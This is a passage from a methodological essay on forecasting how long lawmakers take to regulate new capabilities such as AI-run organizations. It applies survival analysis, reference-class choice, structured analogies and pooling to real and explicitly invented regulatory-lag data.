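effective number of cases = n / design effect

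Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in the logarithms that comes from differences between waves. Suppose the 24 invented cases form four waves of six, with a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5, and 24 / 2.5 = 9.6, so the 24 cases contain about as much information on the median as ten independent ones. With n = 10 and t = 2.262 in the earlier formula, the median's interval widens from 13–28 years to about 10–36 years.

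The correlation of 0.3 is as invented as the lags, and four waves are too few to estimate a real one well. A forecaster can instead try several values:

| Correlation within a wave | Effective cases, rounded | 95% interval for the median, in years | 95% predictive interval, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 13 to 28 | 3 to 127 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 12 to 31 | 3 to 137 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 10 to 36 | 2 to 161 |
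| 0.5 | 7 | 8 to 44 | 2 to 200 |

These intervals are approximate and may still be too narrow. Treating each wave's average as a single observation leaves only four data points, which raises t to 3.182. At a correlation of 0.3, the median's interval then becomes about 8 to 48 years.

Adding more cases from the same four waves would help only up to a point, because the effective number of cases cannot exceed the number of waves divided by the correlation, which is 4 / 0.3, or about 13. A study of one country can therefore add many well-documented statutes and gain little precision. Cases from other periods, or from countries where political changes came at different times, would add more information if they were comparable.

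Clustering also weakens the result that assumed no particular distribution. The lag for AI-run organizations will probably end in a new wave, so it is not interchangeable with lags that share a wave. If all six lags in each wave were identical, the data would contain only four distinct values, and the next lag would have a 60 percent (3/5) chance of falling within their range. With a correlation of 0.3 within waves, the chance is between 60 and 92 percent.

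### Class sizes in transport forecasting

Transport planners have much larger reference classes and have seen what happens when a class grows. In *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, Oxford Global Projects (2020) expanded the classes that Flyvbjerg built for the British government in 2004. The table compares cost overruns in the old and new classes, measured from the decision to build.

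| Class | Projects, 2004 | Projects, 2020 | Median overrun, 2004 and 2020 | 80th percentile, 2004 and 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 46 | 355 | 40%, then 19% | 57%, then 60% |
| Roads | 172 | 977 | 15%, then 16% | 32%, then 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 117 | 23%, then 20% | 55%, then 62% |

The larger classes did not narrow the range of outcomes. The gap between the median and the 80th percentile grew in all three, from 17 to 41 percentage points for rail. Similarly, going from 24 invented lags to 1,000 barely changed the predictive interval.

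The rail median fell by 21 points, and sampling error alone is unlikely to explain that. Flyvbjerg reported a standard deviation of about 38 points for rail, so 46 projects should have fixed the median to within roughly 14 points either way. The added projects probably differed from the original ones or came from sources that measured costs differently. An interval for the median lag would miss the same kind of problem, because it allows for chance in drawing the cases but not for a historian who drew them from an unrepresentative part of history.

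By transport standards, a class of 24 is small but usable. *Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls in Urban Rail and Other Infrastructure* (2013) has cost data for 44 urban rail projects but compares forecast and actual passenger numbers for only 24. Flyvbjerg and Budzier suggest starting with at least 20 to 30 projects. Oxford Global Projects considers fewer than 20 too few, so it recommended international data instead of British classes of 18 rail projects and 6 bridges and tunnels. The 24 invented lags meet this minimum if they are independent, but not if correlation between them leaves only ten effective cases.

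The standard of 20 to 30 projects rests on limited evidence. De Reyck and colleagues wrote that comparing forecasts made since 2004 with the projects' final costs could strengthen the case for it. They also suggested repeatedly removing random projects from each class and recalculating the overrun to see how much it varied.

Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016) had already run a similar check on a small reference class in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects*. They aimed for 25 road projects, as a compromise between statistical validity and the work of searching archives, but had usable cost data from the earliest planning stage for only 18. They removed each project in turn and used the other 17 to work out how much to add to its original estimate. An even chance of covering the cost required adding 14 to 18 percent, depending on which project was removed, and an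 80 percent chance required adding 41 to 46 percent. The projects' actual costs ranged from 52 percent below their estimates to 68 percent above.

The increase meant to cover 80 percent of projects covered 14 of the 18, or 78 percent, so the small class described its own members well. A historian could test lags in the same way, but removing one case at a time would leave the other cases from its wave in the data. Removing a whole wave, for example by forecasting the New Deal's lags from the other three, would be a harder test and closer to forecasting a response in a future wave.

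## Counting the capabilities that were never regulated

Data on past lags usually come from histories of regulation, which omit capabilities that never got a statute. Studying only the capabilities that lawmakers eventually regulated creates survivorship bias. It makes lags look shorter than they were, because the longest ones are the most likely to be still running. Restoring the 16 lags that are still open corrects this in the invented data set.

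### Adding the open lags

The lag for a capability that is still unregulated, such as Branwen's 15 years for high-frequency trading, is only a minimum, which statisticians call a right-censored observation. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (Chen, 2024) gives the example of coma patients who have not yet woken. Dropping them from a study would be unwise, because whatever keeps them unconscious may also make them less likely to wake. Similarly, a capability can stay unregulated because its users are powerful or its harms are hard to see, so a data set that omits unregulated capabilities leaves out the cases where those obstacles are greatest.

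The simplest way to include open lags uses the hazard rate, the chance per year that a capability not yet regulated becomes regulated. Suppose this rate, h, stays the same however long the wait has lasted. The chance that a capability is still unregulated after t years is then e^(−ht), and the mean lag is 1/h. An open lag of t years contributes e^(−ht) to the likelihood of the data, and a completed lag contributes h × e^(−ht), because the response also had to come at that moment. Multiplying the contributions of all 40 invented cases gives:

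likelihood = h^24 × e^(−1,152h)

The 1,152 is the total number of years that the capabilities spent waiting: 24 × 28 = 672 years for the completed lags and 16 × 30 = 480 for the open ones. The likelihood is greatest when

h = regulatory responses / years of exposure = 24 / 1,152 ≈ 2.1% a year

Each open case adds years of exposure without adding a response, which lowers the rate and lengthens the mean lag.

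| Invented data set | Completed lags only | With the open lags |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory responses | 24 | 24 |
| Years of exposure | 672 | 1,152 |
| Mean lag | 28 years | 48 years |
| Chance of regulation within 10 years | 30% | 19% |
| Chance of regulation within 25 years | 59% | 41% |
| Chance of a lag over 50 years | 17% | 35% |

Averaging all 40 durations gives 28.8 years, but this doesn't solve the problem, because it treats the 16 open lags as if lawmakers had regulated all of those capabilities this year.

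The correction matters most for long lags. The chance that a lag exceeds Branwen's five years rises only from 84 to 90 percent, but the chance that it exceeds 50 years doubles. With 24 responses, the 95 percent interval for the mean lag runs from about 32 to 72 years, which excludes the 28-year mean estimated from completed lags alone. If regulation came in waves, so that the responses amount to only about ten independent cases, as in the earlier example, the interval widens to about 26 to 90 years and just includes 28.

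A constant rate is a strong assumption. In finance, the chance of a new law is low while prices rise and much higher after a crash. The rate may still be roughly steady when averaged over many capabilities with crises at unpredictable times. It could also fall over time, because lawmakers deal with the easy cases first. In that case, the chance of regulation in the first ten years would be above 19 percent, and a capability that had already gone unregulated for decades would be less likely to be regulated than the constant rate implies.

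### When the open lags are missing

A forecaster can include open lags, those of capabilities still unregulated, only after finding them. In right truncation, a case can enter the data only if its outcome has already occurred, so the researcher doesn't know how many cases are missing. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with right censoring by drawing the same delays twice. If researchers enroll people at infection, those who don't yet have symptoms stay in the data as right-censored cases. If researchers enroll people when symptoms appear, those cases are missing. Similarly, a historian who lists capabilities as they come into use will record the unregulated ones as open lags, while one who works backwards from statutes will miss them and have a truncated sample.

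Epidemiologists have measured how much this distorts estimates. Overton, Stage and colleagues (2020), in *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks*, studied the incubation period of COVID-19, the time from infection to symptoms, in 65 people who had left Wuhan. Their data ended on January 20, 2020. Someone infected on January 17 would be in the data only if they fell ill within about three days, so short incubation periods were overrepresented.

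The correction starts from each person's possible dates of infection and allows for the chance that symptoms would have appeared before the cutoff. It raised the mean incubation period by about a third, from 3.49 to 4.69 days. The estimated chance of an incubation period longer than 14 days rose proportionally more, from 0.06 to 0.75 percent. A quarantine covering 99 percent of cases would have to last 14 days instead of 10. As a check, Overton and colleagues applied the method to a larger set of 162 cases with a later cutoff and to 52 people infected outside Wuhan. Both gave a mean of 4.84 days.

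Truncation distorts delay estimates more when an epidemic is growing, because most infections are recent. Charniga and colleagues cite research in which ignoring truncation cut the estimated mean delay by up to half. Estimates of regulatory lags would have the same problem if new capabilities now appear more often than they did in the nineteenth century.

Counting only the capabilities that were regulated can also create a false trend. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, describe a sample of people who had died of COVID-19 by April 5, 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on March 20 could be included only if they died within 16 days, and someone whose symptoms began on March 31 only if they died within five. The later patients would seem to have died faster even if the disease had not changed.

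Regulatory lags behave the same way. Suppose that lags have always averaged 48 years, with a constant hazard rate, and that a historian in 2026 collects only the completed ones. These would average about 34 years for capabilities that came into use in 1926, but only about 13 years for those that came into use in 1996, because no completed lag from 1996 could be longer than 30 years. The historian might conclude that lawmakers had become much quicker, and a forecaster might extend the trend to AI-run organizations, even though only the time available for a response had changed.

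Seaman and colleagues explain that truncated data contain no information on what share of delays exceeds the longest one the sample could have included, so no correction can recover that share. A curve can fit every observed delay perfectly whether the share is zero or 99.9 percent. Even a complete collection of statutes therefore cannot show how many capabilities were never regulated. To find out, a researcher would have to list capabilities from sources that do not depend on regulation, such as patent records or trade directories, and then check which ones lawmakers regulated.

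### "Never" and "not yet"

The constant-rate model assumes that lawmakers will eventually regulate everything. A cure model drops that assumption. Medical statisticians developed it around 1950 for cancer patients, some of whom would never relapse. With c as the share of capabilities that lawmakers will never regulate:

share still unregulated after t years = c + (1 − c) × e^(−ht)

Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, note that nobody is immune to death, so in studies of mortality the "cured" are long-term survivors whose risk has become negligible. "Never regulated" should likewise mean that the chance of regulation has become negligible, since a legislature can always regulate a capability later.

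If c is above zero, the share still unregulated eventually levels off at c. But *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction* cautions that this plateau gives a usable estimate only when the record is long enough. Two invented histories show why. In one, lawmakers eventually regulate every capability, after a mean of 48 years. In the other, they never regulate 30 percent of capabilities and regulate the rest after a mean of 28 years.

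| Years since first use | Still unregulated if none escape | Still unregulated if 30% escape |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81% | 79% |
| 20 | 66% | 64% |
| 30 | 54% | 54% |
| 50 | 35% | 42% |
| 100 | 12% | 32% |
| 200 | 2% | 30% |

For the first 30 years the columns differ by no more than two points, which is less than one capability in a set of 40. At 50 years the gap is about three capabilities, which chance could easily produce. As Mudunkotuwa and colleagues say of patients, the cases still open late on could belong to either group, and we can't tell which from the data.

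The tutorial includes a test of whether a record is long enough. The analyst divides the share still waiting among those who will eventually have the event by the share still waiting in the whole population, and the result should be below 5 percent. In the invented history where 30 percent escape, it is 63 percent after 30 years and doesn't fall below 5 percent until about year 117. A looser standard requires that fewer than 10 percent of those who will eventually have the event still be waiting, which would take about 64 years in the same history. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues, 2026) traces this standard to a 2009 study. High-frequency trading, which began in 1998, is far too recent to meet either standard.

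Silva-Resende and colleagues warn that short records often exaggerate the share of cases that will never have the event, because cases where it comes late look like cases where it never comes. The error is hard to correct. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues report that when six cancer trials were analyzed at two dates each, the early estimates of mean survival could differ meaningfully from the later ones, in an unpredictable direction. A forecaster therefore cannot apply a standard uplift of the kind planners use for rail projects.

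Whether some capabilities permanently escape regulation hardly matters for near-term forecasts. The chance of regulation within ten years is 19 percent if none escape and 21 percent if 30 percent do. By 2075, about 49 years after the Stockholm café opened, the chances are 64 and 58 percent, respectively. A group that includes permanent escapes has no finite mean lag, but the median can still be used. It is 33 years if none escape and 35 years if 30 percent do.

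### Very late American cases

The table gives four real American cases.

| Case | Start | First national controls | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos in workplaces | 1927, lung disease named | 1971, emergency exposure limit | 44 |
| PFAS in drinking water | 1951, industrial use | 2024, first enforceable limits | 73 |
| Credit rating agencies | 1909, first published bond ratings | 2006, Credit Rating Agency Reform Act | 97 |
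| Data brokers | 1969, founding of the company that became Acxiom | No general federal law by the end of 2024 | More than 55 |

Data brokers collect and sell personal information, usually about people who have never dealt with them. The Federal Trade Commission asked Congress to pass a law on them in 2014. Ten years later Congress barred them from selling sensitive data to foreign adversaries, but this did not affect most of their business. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers data used for decisions on credit, jobs and insurance, so the open lag applies only to the rest of the trade.

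The two chemical cases come from *Too Little Too Late* (Schwartz, 2022), a study of "contaminants of emerging concern", substances whose harm is not fully known. Doctors had named asbestosis by 1927, and workers had won a compensation case by 1932, but asbestos use grew during and after the Second World War. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration set its first limit in 1971, soon after it opened. Asbestos had been in common use since the Industrial Revolution, so a lag measured from first commercial use would be much longer than the 44 years between 1927 and 1971.

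PFAS are a class of more than 9,000 long-lasting chemicals used in food packaging, nonstick pans and firefighting foam. Manufacturers' tests pointed to toxic effects in animals as early as 1950. When Schwartz wrote, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had no enforceable limit for them in drinking water, and a data set closed that year would have recorded an open lag of 71 years. The EPA issued limits in April 2024, so it would have been a mistake to class PFAS as "never regulated" in that data set.

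Schwartz's explanation draws partly on the legal scholar William Buzbee's idea of a "regulatory commons". When several agencies could act on a problem and none has the main responsibility, each can wait for the others, and the public doesn't know which one to blame. The idea could apply to an AI-run organization that trades securities, hires people and sells to consumers, since it would fall under several agencies at once.

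Schwartz treats three substances as representative of the whole group, but they are chosen examples, and the study does not count the contaminants that regulators dealt with promptly. The four cases in the table have the same weakness because they were selected for being late. They show that American lags of 70 years or more still happen, but averaging their lags with those of famous statutes would replace one selection bias with another.

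### Regulation at or before first use

Histories of regulatory lag also tend to omit capabilities that had no lag, because there was no long wait or scandal to write about. Congress placed nuclear technology under a government monopoly in 1946 and opened it to licensed private companies in 1954. The first full-scale American nuclear power plant opened in 1957, so the industry was regulated before it had customers. The lags of 4 and 33 years given earlier for nuclear power are counted from before any commercial use.

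Recombinant DNA, genetic material spliced together from different organisms, is a similar case. Biologists first made it in the early 1970s. The National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines in 1976, six years before American regulators approved the first drug made with it, human insulin. The guidelines were binding only on institutions that received the agency's funding, so they would not count under a strict definition of effective powers.

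Schwartz's third substance, the insecticide chlorpyrifos, entered a licensing system that already existed. Dow Chemical patented it in 1966 and registered it under federal pesticide law at about the same time, so its lag is zero. Environmental groups asked the EPA in 2007 to ban it on food crops, and the agency did so in 2021 after a court order. Another court threw out that decision in 2023. If only a ban on food use counts as the regulatory response, the lag is 55 years.

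Leaving out cases like these makes regulation look slower than it was. Suppose a wider search added five capabilities regulated at first use to the 40 in the invented data set. Five of the 45, or 11 percent, would have a lag of zero, and the other 40 would still average 48 years. The estimated chance that a new capability is regulated within ten years would rise from 19 to 28 percent, close to the 30 percent estimated from completed lags alone. The errors from omitting never-regulated capabilities and those regulated at first use nearly cancel here only because the invented number is five. That number could be far larger if every licensed pesticide counted as a separate capability, so the researcher has to decide whether to count products or the industry that makes them.

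The 28 percent applies to a capability not yet in use. The Stockholm café opened without any regulator for AI-run organizations, so the lag for these organizations cannot be zero. The ten-year chance therefore returns to 19 percent. Capabilities that lawmakers regulated two or three years after first use still belong in the calculation as short completed lags.

### Capabilities that needed no regulator

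Some capabilities remain unregulated because they do little harm. Counting them as failures of oversight would exaggerate how long dangerous capabilities go unregulated. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner studied the related question of false alarms in a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). They collected 88 cases in which someone had claimed that regulators overreacted to a health or environmental risk, then compared each claim with the later scientific evidence.

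A case counted as a regulatory false alarm only if an authority had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk was not there. Only four of the 88 cases met this standard: the American decision in 1976 to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, extra corn planting in 1971 against an expected crop disease, and restrictions on irradiated food. About a third of the 88 involved real risks, and in another third the evidence was still uncertain or disputed.

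Another group consisted of alarms that led to no regulation, such as the claimed links between coffee and pancreatic cancer and between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism. Large studies of the vaccine found no link to autism, and health agencies continued to recommend it. A researcher who recorded that alarm as an open lag would mistake a sound decision for a delay.

Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced because false alarms are rare compared with warnings that regulators ignored. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that most complaints of overreaction are unfounded. Most of the 88 cases came from a handful of books and reports written to find overreaction, so the collection cannot show what share of unregulated capabilities is harmless, especially among those that never alarmed anyone.

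If six of the 16 open capabilities in the invented data set needed no regulator, removing them cuts the years of exposure from 1,152 to 972 and the mean lag from 48 to 40.5 years. The chance of regulation within ten years rises from 19 to 22 percent. If two of the 24 completed cases also needed no regulator, removing them too lowers the chance to 21 percent.

Forecasters should include harmless cases when estimating how soon lawmakers will act on a new capability, because nobody knows in advance which capabilities will prove harmless. But they should exclude those cases when estimating how long AI-run organizations would go unchecked if they turned out to be dangerous. Excluding them requires judging the harm in each case, and Hansen and Tickner could not settle about a third of theirs even with decades of research to consult.

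## Choosing and weighting cases that differ

The calculations so far are based on a single class that contains railroads, derivatives and pesticides, with AI-run organizations as its next member. Choosing a different class can shift the forecast by decades, and there is no purely statistical way to determine which choice is right.

### One firm, many classes

The English logician John Venn described this difficulty in 1876. Any person or event has countless properties, so it belongs to countless classes, and the frequency of an outcome differs from one class to another. Venn asked how likely John Smith, a consumptive Englishman aged fifty, was to reach sixty-one. Records of people with consumption (tuberculosis) would give a lower answer than records of fifty-year-old Englishmen. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named this the problem of the reference class and advised using the narrowest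 class that still has reliable statistics.

American courts faced this problem in the case of Charles Shonubi, a heroin smuggler arrested at New York's JFK Airport in 1991. His sentence depended partly on how much he had carried on seven earlier, undetected trips. Prosecutors offered figures for other Nigerian smugglers caught there between his first and last trips. But he also belonged to the class of all smugglers caught at JFK, and using that class could have given a different total.

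The narrowest class for AI-run firms is firms that AI systems already run, and it contains no completed lags. At least four wider classes share some feature with AI-run firms. The American lags in this table end at the first national law or enforceable limit.

| Class | Shared feature | Two lags |
|---|---|---|
| New corporate forms | A new way to organize and control a business | Trusts, 8 years (Standard Oil's trust in 1882 to the Sherman Act in 1890); mutual funds, 16 years (1924 to the Investment Company Act in 1940) |
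| Financial innovations | Dealings that outsiders cannot easily see | Over-the-counter derivatives, 29 years; securities, 143 years |
| Hazardous products | Harm that may appear long after first use | Asbestos in workplaces, 44 years; PFAS in drinking water, 73 years |
| General-purpose technologies | Uses in many industries at once | Aviation, 23 years; railroads, 57 years |

The pairs average 12, 86, 59 and 40 years, in the order of the table. Two hand-picked cases cannot establish the average for a class, and the start dates follow different rules. Still, a forecaster could defend using any of the four classes, and that choice could change the forecast from roughly a decade to most of a century.

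The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that people who treat probability as a degree of belief face the problem too, because they still have to decide which facts about Smith to base the belief on. He proposed treating every probability as conditional. Smith has one chance of reaching sixty-one given that he is an Englishman of fifty and another given that he has consumption, and the two do not conflict. But an insurer quoting Smith a price still has to choose one.

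James Franklin, another philosopher, proposed in 2010 that a feature belongs in the definition of the class only if the outcome varies with it. A valuer compares a house with others that have the same number of bathrooms, because that number affects the price, but ignores the owner's eye color, which doesn't. For regulatory lags, the relevant features might include how visible the harm is, whether one agency has clear responsibility, and whether the industry itself wants rules. Even if each feature has only two values, the three together divide 24 cases into eight groups averaging three cases each, which is too few to show which features matter.

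### Early on one product, late on another

Country seems like an obvious feature to match cases on. If some governments were generally quick to regulate and others slow, a forecaster could measure the American government's usual speed and apply it to AI-run organizations.

Coad, Biggi and Giuliani (2021), in *Asbestos, leaded petrol, and other aberrations*, tested whether countries that act early on one harm also act early on others. They collected the years in which countries banned leaded petrol, asbestos, the insecticide DDT, smoking in public places and plastic bags, and made drivers wear seatbelts. Comparing countries on the same measure avoids much of the argument about start dates, since every country is responding to the same thing. How early a country adopted one measure was not strongly related to how early it adopted another.

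Wealth was often a poor predictor of early bans as well. Similarly, *Trade, Technology, and the Environment* (Lovely and Popp, 2008) reports that countries that regulated coal-fired power plants after 1980 generally did so at a much lower income per person than the early adopters. Later countries can copy rules and buy equipment that the early adopters had to develop, so their lags are not independent of the earlier ones. If another country regulates AI-run organizations first, the American lag could be shorter for the same reason.

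These findings make a single "typical lag" hard to interpret. An average over American cases depends heavily on which capabilities the historian included, and it does not measure a steady trait of American government. Replacing a few financial cases with product bans would change the average even if Congress had behaved the same way. A quick response to one technology also gives little reason to expect a quick response to the next.

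The evidence is still indirect because all six measures concern products or habits whose harms to health, safety or the environment were already under discussion, and none concerns a kind of organization. A country's place in the order of adoption also doesn't show how many years it took to act, so the study can't be used to calculate a separate average lag for each class.

### Structured analogies

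Instead of building a class, officials often rely on one familiar case. When the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, its decision makers judged the British port of Milford Haven the most comparable site and looked no further. Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, retell the story and propose a procedure that makes people look further:

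1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the case, with a list of possible outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits experts, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible, without yet considering how close they are.
4. The expert lists similarities and differences, rates each analogy from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one on the list.
5. The administrator turns the ratings into a forecast by a fixed rule, such as adopting the outcome of the highest-rated analogy.

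Green and Armstrong tested this on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover bid and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised the conflicts that had already happened and discarded answers from experts who recognized them. The percentages are averages across the eight conflicts.

| Source of the forecast | Correct | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
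| Random choice | 28% | n/a |
| Experts using unaided judgment | 32% | 106 |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% | 97 |
| Experts with one analogy | 38% | 53 |
| Experts with two or more analogies | 56% | 44 |
| Experts with two or more analogies and direct experience of the closest | 60% | 23 |

Part of the gain came from using the administrator's rule, rather than the experts' judgment, to turn the analogies into predictions. When the experts made their own predictions after listing analogies, they were right 42 percent of the time. In 22 cases, an expert's prediction contradicted the expert's own analogies. Those predictions were right 25 percent of the time, while the administrator's rule, applied to the same analogies, was right 45 percent of the time. Experts with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than those with less.

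The 60 percent figure rests on only 23 forecasts, and Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to methods at random. People who can recall several close analogies may be better forecasters for other reasons. The experts were choosing among three to six decisions, none of which specified timing, so the test is weak evidence of how well the method would predict a number of years. To forecast a lag, the administrator would have to offer bands such as "under 10 years" and "10 to 25 years".

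Experts also have less direct experience with regulatory lags. Someone who negotiated the Dodd-Frank Act could describe the derivatives case from memory, but nobody alive worked on the railroad acts. Experts asked for analogies will tend to remember capabilities that led to famous statutes, which brings back survivorship bias. The administrator can reduce this bias by asking each expert for at least one capability that lawmakers never regulated.

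### Weighting by similarity

A forecaster can also keep every case in a reference class and give the closer ones more weight. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) ran two tests of how best to use analogies. In one, on private equity investment decisions, a reference class of analogies performed better than a few cases familiar to the decision maker.

Simple Model's *Challenges Forecasting Private Equity Returns*, which draws on David Epstein's book *Range*, shows how large the bias can be. Investors predicted the return on a deal they were working on closely, for which they set out the steps to success, and on outside deals they had examined only superficially. On average, they expected a 50 percent higher return on their own deals, although all the deals were very similar.

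The other test involved forecasting film revenues. The forecast used ratings of how similar the new film was to each of 40 others. In McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'*, Lovallo says the material for each film was a poster and a one- or two-line description. The similarity-based forecasts did better than regression models, which estimate revenue from a film's measured features.

In its simplest form, the method is a weighted average:

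forecast = sum of (rating × outcome) / sum of ratings

Working enforcement took 32 years for derivatives, 76 for railroad rates and 24 for aviation. If an expert rates these cases' similarity to AI-run organizations at 8, 3 and 1, the forecast is the weighted average, (8 × 32 + 3 × 76 + 1 × 24) / 12, or about 42 years. If another expert thinks railroads are the closest match and swaps the first two ratings, the forecast rises to about 61 years. Unequal weights also reduce the effective number of cases, which is the square of the sum of the ratings divided by the sum of their squares. Here that is 144 / 74, so the three cases count as about two.

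The two sets of experiments gave conflicting results on how to use the ratings. Green and Armstrong tested four rules that used all the analogies, including three that weighted them by similarity. These rules were right 39 to 40 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for following the closest analogy. A likely reason is that their experts supplied about two usable analogies per forecast (210 for 97 forecasts), too few for averaging to cancel out much of the error, while the film forecasts drew on 40 cases.

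Film forecasters can check their weights against box-office figures within months, but there are too few completed regulatory lags to check weights in the same way. The best available safeguard is to collect ratings from people who know what each capability was but not how long it went unregulated, so that they can't choose ratings to produce the lag they already expect.

### Partial pooling

Similarity weighting still needs somebody to judge each case. Partial pooling instead sorts the cases into classes and lets the data determine how far to trust each class's own average. A class with many cases keeps an estimate close to that average, while a class with few cases borrows from the rest. The formulas are:

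class estimate = w × class mean + (1 − w) × overall mean

w = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

Here n is the number of cases in the class, σ is the standard deviation among cases within a class, and τ is the standard deviation among the true means of the classes. The more the classes differ, the larger τ is, and as w rises from near zero toward one, each class's estimate shifts from the overall mean toward the class's own mean.

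Suppose the 24 invented completed lags fall into the four classes above. As before, the calculation uses logarithms, so the means become medians when converted back to years. Let σ be 0.8 and τ be 0.4, which together give a standard deviation of about 0.9, the value used earlier for the whole set. Then σ²/τ² is 4 and w is n / (n + 4).

| Invented class | Cases | Class's own median, in years | Weight w | Partially pooled median, in years |
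|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial innovations | 12 | 17 | 0.75 | 17 |
| General-purpose technologies | 6 | 21 | 0.60 | 20 |
| Hazardous products | 4 | 32 | 0.50 | 25 |
| New corporate forms | 2 | 9 | 0.33 | 15 |

The overall median is 19 years. Pooling narrows the range of class medians from 9–32 years to 15–25 years. The estimate for new corporate forms changes the most in proportion, because its two short lags could easily be luck. All the estimates are still too short, since they leave out the 16 open lags.

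If AI-run organizations are their own class, they have no completed lags, so w is zero and the estimate is the overall 19 years. After four completed lags, perhaps from different countries, their own record would count for half of the estimate. This avoids choosing one of the four classes, but it still relies on exchangeability, now between classes, which means that before anyone sees its lags, the new class has to be as likely as any other to be fast or slow.

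Four classes are too few to estimate τ well, and the estimates for small classes depend on τ. The estimate for new corporate forms is 12 years if τ is 0.8 and 17 if τ is 0.2. Findings like those of Coad and colleagues could help set τ when the groups are countries. If countries that act early on one product are only slightly more likely to act early on another, countries differ little in general speed, and the average for one country should move most of the way toward the average for all of them.

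Pooling also does little to narrow the range for a single case. If a forecaster knew the whole set's median exactly, a 95 percent range would run from that median divided by about 5.8 to 5.8 times the median. Knowing the case's class and that class's exact median would lower this factor only to 4.8, because most of the variation is among cases within a class.

### How the combination rule changes the answer

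When reference classes disagree, the rule for combining them can matter as much as the data. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) gathers reference classes for the chance that superhuman AI would cause human extinction. One class uses the share of other species that die out when a much more intelligent species arrives. The estimates for a fifty-year period range from zero to 67 percent. Their weighted arithmetic mean is 6.69 percent, and their weighted geometric mean is 0.524 percent, about a thirteenth as much.

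The source estimates differ widely because they depend on which species are counted in the reference class. About half of large animal species died out after humans arrived, which gives 50 percent if only humans are counted. Freitas-Groff knew of no other ape that had caused an extinction, so averaging over the eight species of great ape gives 6.25 percent per species, and averaging over 450 species of primate gives 0.11 percent. The arithmetic mean of 50 and 0.11 percent is 25 percent, because the large number dominates. Freitas-Groff instead takes the geometric mean of the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), which gives about 3 percent.

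A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces each zero with the next smallest estimate, and the result depends partly on how small that estimate is. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that the weights are also subjective. Averaged over all the extinction classes, the fifty-year chance is 3.75 percent with an arithmetic mean and 0.03 percent with a geometric mean. Freitas-Groff describes the document as rough, and some entries need checking. For existing AI systems, the geometric mean is given as 0.139 percent, but an average of the listed estimates cannot exceed the largest of them, 0.104 percent.

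Regulatory lags vary less, so the choice between the two means has a smaller effect. The four averages of 12, 86, 59 and 40 years have an arithmetic mean of 49 and a geometric mean of 39. With lags, a forecaster must also choose whether to average the years or the hazard rates. Suppose the forecaster gives equal weight to two classes with constant hazard rates. One has a 10 percent chance of regulation each year and a mean lag of 10 years, and the other has a 1 percent chance and a mean lag of 100 years.

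| What the forecaster averages | Result | Chance of regulation within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Mean lags | 55 years | 17% |
| Probabilities for the 10 years | n/a | 36% |
| Hazard rates | 5.5% a year | 42% |

Averaging the probabilities is correct if the forecaster believes that one of the two classes is right but doesn't know which. The 55-year mean instead describes a medium-slow class that nobody proposed. Averaging probabilities also preserves the disagreement between the classes, so the forecast shows a fairly good chance of an early response and a substantial chance of a very late one.

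### The dispute over outside views

Some writers on AI doubt that any combination of reference classes can work for something this new. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, accepts the outside view for problems from what he calls "a barrel of causally similar problems". In the dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*, one speaker objects that the character Plato's argument about the existence of souls generalizes across processes with different internal mechanisms, whereas Kahneman generalized over things almost as alike as flips of the same coin. For problems without close precedents, Yudkowsky recommends a "weak inside view", in which one thinks through the causes and draws only loose, qualitative conclusions where the support is heavily one-sided.

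The economist Robin Hanson takes the opposite position. People can easily invent new mechanisms and theories, so he wants them tested first on familiar matters, where mistakes show up. For unfamiliar matters, he would rely on concepts that have already proved useful. Yudkowsky replies that everyone who takes the outside view seems to choose a different reference class and get a different answer. When each side keeps insisting on its own class, the dispute is called "reference class tennis". He also objects that a forecast from a single class is often more specific than anyone's knowledge justifies.

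Yudkowsky's objection about causes applies more strongly to the phase of a regulatory lag from capability to trigger than to the phase from trigger to law. The later phase runs through the same Congress, committees and courts as before, so past cases share much of its causal structure. The earlier phase depends on how AI-run organizations fail and who notices, so past cases are a much weaker guide to it. That phase also accounted for most of the lag in regulating railroad rates, securities and derivatives.

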